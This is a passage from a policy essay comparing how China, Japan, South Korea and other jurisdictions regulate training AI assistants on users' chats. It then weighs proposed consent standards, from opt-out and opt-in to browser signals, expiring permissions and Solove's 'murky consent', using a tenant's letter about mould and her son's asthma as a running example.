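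China went further for AI companions, in rules that took effect on 15 July 2026. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers may not train on sensitive personal information in users' conversations without separate consent, unless another law allows it. Users can also copy and delete their chat histories, and providers need explicit consent to pass conversations to third parties. The full text, translated into Japanese in the law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), also requires providers to get a parent's consent before processing the personal information of children under 14.

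Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* describes an earlier draft that required opt-in consent for all user interaction data as well as sensitive information, which Geopolitechs called burdensome for developers. The final text requires opt-in consent only for sensitive information. Since the general privacy law already requires separate consent for such information, the final rule mainly makes it explicit that this includes training.

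The scope is also narrow, because work assistants, question-answering services and educational tools are exempt as long as they do not involve continuing emotional interaction. A parent who tells an AI companion about her son's asthma has this protection, but the tenant who tells a general assistant the same thing has to rely on the privacy law and the recommended standard. Providers also have to separate sensitive remarks from the rest of a conversation, which again depends on filters with unknown error rates. It would be simpler and safer for them to ask for consent to use the whole conversation.

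The companion rules set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious cases, and up to 200,000 yuan for cases that harm someone's life or health. These fines apply only where no other law sets a penalty. The older privacy law allows much larger fines, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover.

### Japan

Japanese law generally lets a company use personal information without consent for purposes it has specified and announced, but the company needs consent for uses that go beyond what is reasonably related to those purposes. A company that listed training from the start can therefore justify it easily, while one that adds training later has to show that it is close enough to the original purpose. Companies need consent to acquire medical history and some other sensitive information, but Japan's guidelines treat people who provide their own information directly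 as having consented. This comes close to inferring consent from use of the service, although it covers only acquiring the information.

In June 2023, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission advised OpenAI to tell users and other people, in Japanese, why it collects their information. It also told the company not to handle sensitive details that users type after opting out of training, unless the company has a legitimate reason. Under that guidance, several American companies would need to justify the exceptions they make to their opt-outs.

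On the same day, the regulator warned businesses that use these services. A business that types customers' personal data into an assistant without their consent may break the law if the provider uses the data for anything other than producing the reply, so the business should check that the provider does not train on it. A Japanese letting agency, for example, would have to check the training setting before pasting in a tenant's email. The person who types in someone else's details is often better placed to protect them than the assistant's maker, on whom American and European debates mostly put the burden. The rule works less well when private individuals enter other people's details, because the law does not cover private individuals.

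Japan is also moving towards easier access to data for AI. A reform plan that its regulator published in January 2026 would let companies share personal data without consent if the recipients use it only to produce statistics, a category that would include some AI development. The plan would also introduce financial penalties for serious violations and more protection for children under 16.

### South Korea

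The South Korean authorities have decided the case most similar to the tenant's. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, ran apps that analysed people's romantic conversations. Users uploaded their chats from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, and the apps estimated how much the other person liked them. The company used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people to develop Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Its privacy policy mentioned "new service development", and the company treated logging in as consent to the policy.

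In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that a general phrase in a policy, followed by a login, did not amount to explicit consent, and that users could not have expected their conversations to train a chatbot. It fined Scatter Lab about 103 million won (roughly $90,000). Some of those affected also sued, and in June 2025 a Seoul court ordered the company to pay a number of them damages of at most a few hundred dollars each.

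The phrase "new service development" is close to "improve our services", but AI companies can point to real differences. Lee Luda was a new product with a different purpose, whereas an improved ChatGPT is arguably the same product. The chatbot also repeated names and addresses from the messages, which made the harm visible. The case still establishes that using an app does not mean agreeing to everything in its policy, and that a regulator can reach this conclusion without a special law on AI.

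The commission has since sought better notice and easier ways to refuse. In March 2024 it asked several developers, including OpenAI, Google and the Korean company Naver, to state clearly that people may review what users type, and to make it easier to remove that material. In 2025 it examined DeepSeek, whose app had stopped taking new downloads in Korea that February. It found that DeepSeek had trained on users' prompts without letting them refuse, and had sent prompts to another Chinese company without consent. DeepSeek added an opt-out during the review.

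Under guidance from August 2025, a developer that wants to train on its own customers' data should consider whether training is part of the purpose for which it collected the data, or reasonably related to that purpose. If it is neither, the developer needs a separate legal basis, such as consent. Under that test, a developer that trains its assistant on users' chats to improve the assistant's answers is in a better position than Scatter Lab was, but it would need to explain the connection to users before they start typing.

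### The rules side by side

The table shows how each jurisdiction treats companies that want to train on their users' chats. The Brazilian row is the least certain because the decision there concerned public posts.

| Jurisdiction | Can training be on by default? | Notice required | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Yes for new chats; the FTC expects express agreement for data collected under a stricter promise | No general duty, but statements must not mislead | FTC orders, sometimes including deletion of models; large fines mainly for breaking an order |
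| California | Probably, if users reasonably expect it | Privacy notice and a public summary of training data | Action by state officials |
| Connecticut | Yes for ordinary data; consent for sensitive data | A statement on whether personal data trains large language models | Action by the attorney general |
| European Union | Possibly, with a right to object; explicit consent for sensitive data in most cases | Separate message about the right to object | Fines, bans and damages |
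| Brazil | Accepted for adults' public posts; undecided for chats | Individual messages by email and in the app, under Meta's plan | Suspension and daily fines |
| China, general assistants | Yes in practice, with refusal within four clicks | Prominent disclosure of the training and of how to refuse | Fines under the privacy law |
| China, AI companions | Not for sensitive information | Request for separate consent | Warnings, suspension and fines |
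| Japan | Yes, if the company has announced the purpose | Published or individual notice of the purpose | Guidance and orders |
| South Korea | Sometimes, if training is closely related to the service | Clear explanation; a login under a vague policy is not enough | Fines and damages |

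## Proposed consent standards and their costs

The law allows companies many arrangements, from a notice with an opt-out setting to a separate consent request for each sensitive subject. Companies, researchers and legislators have proposed seven main standards for training on users' chats. The standards differ most in how they treat a person who never responds. The table shows what would happen to the tenant's letter under each one if she did nothing.

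| Standard | If she does nothing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clear notice with an easy opt-out | The company trains on the letter | People who missed the notice contribute without agreeing |
| Neutral question that users must answer | The letter stays out, but she cannot go on using the assistant | An interruption and some careless answers |
| Opt-in | The letter stays out | Less data, from a less typical group |
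| Opt-in for sensitive topics and minors only | The company trains on the mould complaint and leaves out the asthma, if its software spots it | Sorting errors |
| One signal from her browser or account | If she has set no signal, each company's own default applies | Whoever presets the signal decides for her |
| Permission by purpose and period | Any permission she once gave runs out, and later models leave the letter out | More decisions, and trained models do not forget |
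| Duties that hold whatever she clicked | The company may train on the letter only if the use is expected, low-risk and not against her interests | Legal uncertainty and dependence on active regulators |

### A clear notice and an easy opt-out

Most AI companies favour a notice with an opt-out, though their current versions have gaps. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared five assistants, including Grok and DeepSeek. He proposed that a thumbs-up should not override an opt-out, and that opting out should not affect a user's saved history or how long the company keeps their chats.

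The best argument for opt-out is that training on chats helps people other than the user. Anthropic told users in 2025 that their data would help its systems detect harmful content and flag fewer harmless conversations, and would improve later models at coding, analysis and reasoning. Catching more scams protects people who have never used Claude, so this benefit could in principle justify using data without agreement. But Anthropic gave no figures, and its safety work depends less on the opt-out default than its announcement implied. Anthropic may already train its safeguards models on flagged chats from people who opted out, including harmless chats flagged by mistake, though unflagged chats could still show what the systems missed.

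GitHub's test on data from Microsoft's staff is slightly firmer evidence, though the only gain it reported was that programmers accepted more suggestions, and people sometimes accept code that is wrong. GitHub argues that data from the public would extend the gains to a wider range of work, which is plausible. The test supports using interaction data, but it is not evidence for opt-out, because GitHub did not compare the public's data with data from volunteers.

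Opt-out also spares people a decision. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, cites an estimate that reading privacy notices would take about 201 hours a year. He argues that people who face constant requests click whatever makes the requests go away, and that asking about trivial risks makes people less careful about serious ones. This is a good reason not to ask about every use of data, but a weaker reason not to ask about training, because each of the few assistants a person uses would need to ask only once.

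Companies could also complain of free riding, since people who refuse still get the improved model. If everyone refused, all users would have a worse assistant, so a default that keeps most people in can look like a fair way to share a small burden. But GitHub lets people who opt out keep all their features, so it evidently tolerates some free riding. Business customers also benefit from models trained on consumers' chats while their own chats stay out by default, so it is hard to argue that consumers owe a contribution that businesses do not.

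### Who is missing from the sample

A company that trains only on volunteers' chats may build a model that serves other people less well. Microsoft makes this argument in a passage quoted by King and colleagues, saying that more diverse conversations help its models understand regional languages and cultural references.

A short formula shows when this matters. Let $p$ be the share of users whose chats the company trains on. Let $m_{\text{in}}$ be the share of their chats that concern some subject, such as housing, and $m_{\text{out}}$ the share among everyone else. If all users write equally often, the training sample misstates the subject's true share by

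$$\text{skew} = (1-p)(m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}})$$

Suppose housing accounts for 2% of contributors' chats and 6% of other users' chats. If 30% of users contribute, housing makes up 4.8% of all chats, so the sample understates it by 2.8 percentage points. If 95% contribute, the sample understates it by only 0.2 points. The company could correct the larger error by counting each housing chat about 2.5 times. But that would not help if people facing eviction never volunteer, because the sample would contain none of their chats.

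Collecting more data does not always make a sample more representative. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 Facebook users how much they would want for parts of their Facebook data, and randomly varied the default and the range of prices shown. People asked for 14% to 22% less under opt-out than under opt-in. Those who valued their data least tended to be younger, poorer and less educated, and the framing also affected them more. The framing that gathered the most data could therefore increase this group's share of the sample even further.

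Using these valuations, the researchers estimated what a company would collect under each framing. Switching from the framing that gathered the most data to the least biased one cut bias by 46.5% on average and data volume by only 7.7%. But they found that bias tends to shrink when a large share of people take part, so an opt-out that keeps 95% of users in would probably produce a more representative sample than an opt-in.

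The risk of skewed data is a stronger argument for opt-out than free riding, but companies already accept a large skew when they exclude business customers. The business code that GitHub leaves out is a significant part of programming. A company that can train without business customers' data would need to show why it needs the chats of consumers who never agreed.

The amount of data is less of a problem. King and colleagues put ChatGPT's users at 700 million in August 2025. If one in twenty had agreed to training, 35 million people would have contributed. Kleine Buening and colleagues improved a small model with about 14,000 conversations, though large commercial models need far more. Conversations in rare languages or about unusual problems might still be scarce, but a company could ask for volunteers in those areas.

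Telling people about training can also change what they write. In an experiment by Treiman and colleagues, people who read about the training played differently, and the researchers warn that informed and uninformed people produce systematically different data. If the tenant knew about training, she might leave out her son's asthma. The company would lose that detail, but she would have made the choice the notice is meant to give her.

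### A question with nothing preset

Companies could ask every user a neutral question, with no answer preselected, so that silence does not count as agreement. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse recommended this after their survey-invitation experiments, and some critics of opt-out organ donation want a similar rule for donors. Anthropic has already built most of the screen this requires, but it would still need to leave the training toggle unset and separate it from the button that accepts the new terms.

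The obvious drawback is that the question interrupts people. The tenant opens the app to write to her landlord and sees a screen about model training. She may press either button just to get past it. Suppose a tenth of users do this. If they split evenly between yes and no on a neutral screen, up to one user in twenty would be wrongly recorded as agreeing. If yes were preselected, it could be up to one in ten.

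A company could reduce the pressure on users to choose immediately by adding a "Decide later" button and leaving their chats out of training until they answer. If many people kept postponing, though, the company would lose the same data as under opt-in.

### Opt-in and its substitutes

King and colleagues recommend that policymakers require opt-in consent and that companies never opt children in by default. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) makes the same opt-in recommendation for messaging services that want to train on users' data. A chatbot bill in the Louisiana Legislature defines affirmative consent so that it cannot be inferred from inaction or continued use.

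Opt-in requires the company to persuade the tenant, whereas opt-out leaves her to find the switch herself. The company is much better placed to take the first step, since it knows what it wants and can reach her at any time. In an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, King recalled that about 20 years earlier the industry had convinced the FTC that opt-in would prevent a commercial internet from developing. She thinks companies no longer need that excuse.

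Anthropic's experience counts against the similar claim that AI companies cannot work with opt-in. It did not train on consumers' chats by default until autumn 2025, yet King and colleagues already counted it among the leading developers. Its decision to change does suggest that it thought the extra data was worth having.

Companies could pay for conversations to replace some of the missing ones. In Lin and Strulov-Shlain's experiment, people valued each kind of Facebook data at about $64 on average, with answers capped at $100. At that price, chats from 100,000 people would cost $6.4 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. People may value their chats more than their Facebook data, though, and a fifth of the valuations were above $100. Younger and poorer people would also be more likely to accept a single price, so the company would need to pay some groups more or set quotas.

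Donation is cheaper, and the Swiss voting study suggests that many people will give their chats to an academic project, though fewer may give them to a company that sells subscriptions. Synthetic data, text that a model writes to imitate users, is the cheapest option. King and colleagues mention it as a technical measure but don't estimate how well it would work. Cursor's engineers found that users were the hardest thing to simulate, so invented chats are probably a poor substitute for real reactions, such as the tenant's annoyance at a draft that was too polite.

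Opt-in can also weaken protection for people who agree. Solove argues that a recorded "yes" emboldens a company to use data more aggressively than it would with doubtful consent inferred from a failure to opt out. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, the company stores data much longer when users permit training on it. Opt-in does not stop a company from pressing people until they agree, as American banks did with overdraft fees.

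A draft bill in the U.S. Congress (2026) would address some of this pressure by barring companies from keeping chat logs for longer than five years, with some exceptions, and from charging more or providing a worse service to people who refuse training. Read strictly, the pricing rule would also ban discounts for people who agree, one of the simplest ways to pay for data.

### Opt-in for health and children only

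A narrower rule would require consent only where exposure could do the most harm, such as when the user is a child. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) finds that a small group of US state proposals would restrict AI training on minors' data. A bill in the Arizona Legislature would bar a provider from processing the chats of someone it knows, or should know, is a minor unless a parent agreed. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) would ban all training of chatbots on minors' input and require consent to train on anyone else's.

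On health information, King told Congress in *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users* (2025) that developers should by default remove entire chats that contain sensitive content. This protects the tenant better than deleting only the word "asthma", because the rest of the letter may still identify her family.

A company that excludes health chats from training has to recognise them first. Suppose one chat in twenty concerns health, and the company's software catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of a million chats, it would remove 47,500 about health and 47,500 about other things, and miss 2,500 about health. Losing about 5% of its ordinary chats would do the company little harm, so it could set the software to remove more doubtful cases. A larger drawback is that the next model would learn less from real health questions and might give worse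 answers to people with rare illnesses.

Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" that users would choose for sensitive subjects. It would exclude training and advertising, strictly limit storage, allow little human access and encrypt conversations. The design itself would restrict access, so users would not have to rely on a promise. But the tenant started with a letter about mould, so she would not have chosen Sealed Mode. The assistant could offer to switch modes when she mentions the inhaler. Christakis acknowledges that his recommendations need testing.

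A rule for minors would also not cover her son, because the account belongs to an adult. A company that has to know which users are children may need to check everyone's age, which means collecting more personal data.

### One signal for every service

A browser or account could send a user's choice about training to every assistant. The Global Privacy Control already does this for the sale and sharing of data. When it is switched on, the browser adds a short message to each request it sends to a website. At least a dozen American states require businesses to honour such signals, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026). In California, a business must apply the signal to a logged-in user's whole account. If the signal conflicts with a setting on the business's own site, the signal prevails,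 though the business may ask the user to make an exception.

According to Zucker-Scharff, Brookman and Zimmeck's *Global Privacy Control (GPC) Legal and Implementation Considerations Guide*, GPC is not meant to limit a company's use of personal information within its own service. To cover training on conversations, legislators would need to define a second signal and require companies to obey it. Solove notes that earlier automated signals, such as the "Do Not Track" browser setting, faded into irrelevance, and no American or European law ever enforced Do Not Track.

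He also doubts that one setting can express a person's wishes, because someone might be willing to share a recipe but not a medical worry. He accepts, though, that a general refusal is easy to automate, so the signal would work best for people who never want to contribute.

If the signal came preset, the browser's maker would be making the choice, which *Who sets the consent signal* calls "delegated consent". Colorado addresses this by forbidding pre-installed general-purpose browsers from sending the refusal by default, but it allows products marketed for privacy to do so. The tenant would therefore have to switch the signal on or choose a privacy browser. Some browser makers would also have a conflict of interest over AI training, since Google makes both Chrome and Gemini, and Microsoft makes both Edge and Copilot.

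### Permission by purpose and period

Some medical researchers use dynamic consent, which lets volunteers review and change their permissions during a project. With a similar arrangement for chats, the tenant might let a company use her conversations to detect scams but not in a general model, and set her permission to end after a year. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* recommends two parts of this approach, separate consent for each feature and periodic renewal. Christakis would give users separate controls for safety, analytics and training.

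Consent that expires handles silence well, because if a user agreed once and then forgot, the permission would lapse and the company would have to ask again. The American law on video rental records offers a precedent. It used to require consent for each disclosure of what a person had watched. After Netflix lobbied, Congress allowed one consent to cover all disclosures for up to two years. Solove cites the legal scholar William McGeveran's objection that people think about each film when asked about it, but may forget the embarrassing ones when they give permission in advance.

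More detailed choices bring back the fatigue that opt-out avoids, and they may leave companies with less data than a simple question would. In the Swiss voting study, about two-thirds of the people who used the control panel allowed only academic research.

Expiry also cannot remove the letter from a model already trained on it. King and colleagues point to language models from the Allen Institute for AI that let data owners decide when their data is active. If that approach worked for millions of people with a few letters each, models could stop using a person's letters when permission ended. Until then, the company could wait before training on her chats, to give her time to change her mind.

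### Duties that no click removes

Solove thinks that opt-out and opt-in both rest on a fiction, because people can rarely understand what will happen to their data. He does not want to abolish consent, since the government would then have to decide countless small questions for people, some of whom are happy to trade data for a service. He proposes instead that the law treat most privacy consent as "murky consent", a weak licence that a company can easily lose. A company relying on it would have four duties:

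- to ask in a way that suits the risk, with a notice for low risks, opt-in for greater ones, and warnings that slow people down for the highest
- to respect people's reasonable expectations
- to put people's interests before its own, which Solove calls the duty of loyalty
- to avoid unreasonable risks to individuals and society

AI training is one of his examples. He argues that a line in a privacy notice is not enough if people would not reasonably expect the training, whether the company uses opt-out or opt-in. The test concerns reasonable expectations rather than what most users know, so surveys alone cannot settle it. A company could try to meet the test by explaining the training prominently before the tenant starts typing.

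The duty of loyalty is harder to apply. Read strictly, it could forbid nearly all training on chats, because the benefits go mostly to the company and other users. A looser reading would let the company benefit as long as it did nothing against the tenant's interests, much as a lawyer may charge a fee but not use a client's secrets. Solove thinks organisations owe this duty to the people whose data they process. That would include the landlord, so the company would owe loyalty to both sides of the dispute about the mould. It could best meet both duties by leaving the pasted email out of training.

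These duties would protect people who never open the settings, as well as the landlord, whom the consent standards mostly leave unprotected. Their drawback is uncertainty, because Solove expects regulators and courts to decide case by case what is reasonable. He wants companies to be uncertain so that they take care, but a small developer may find this harder to bear than a large one with a legal department. In an invited response, Elvy (2024), a law professor at the University of California, Davis, moves from the limits of consent to ways of making it more meaningful.

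Solove concedes that weak enforcement could defeat his proposal. AI training makes this problem worse, because he relies on people being able to withdraw consent and regulators being able to declare it invalid, but data is hard to remove from a model once it has been trained. To protect people, regulators would have to review a company's plans before training begins.
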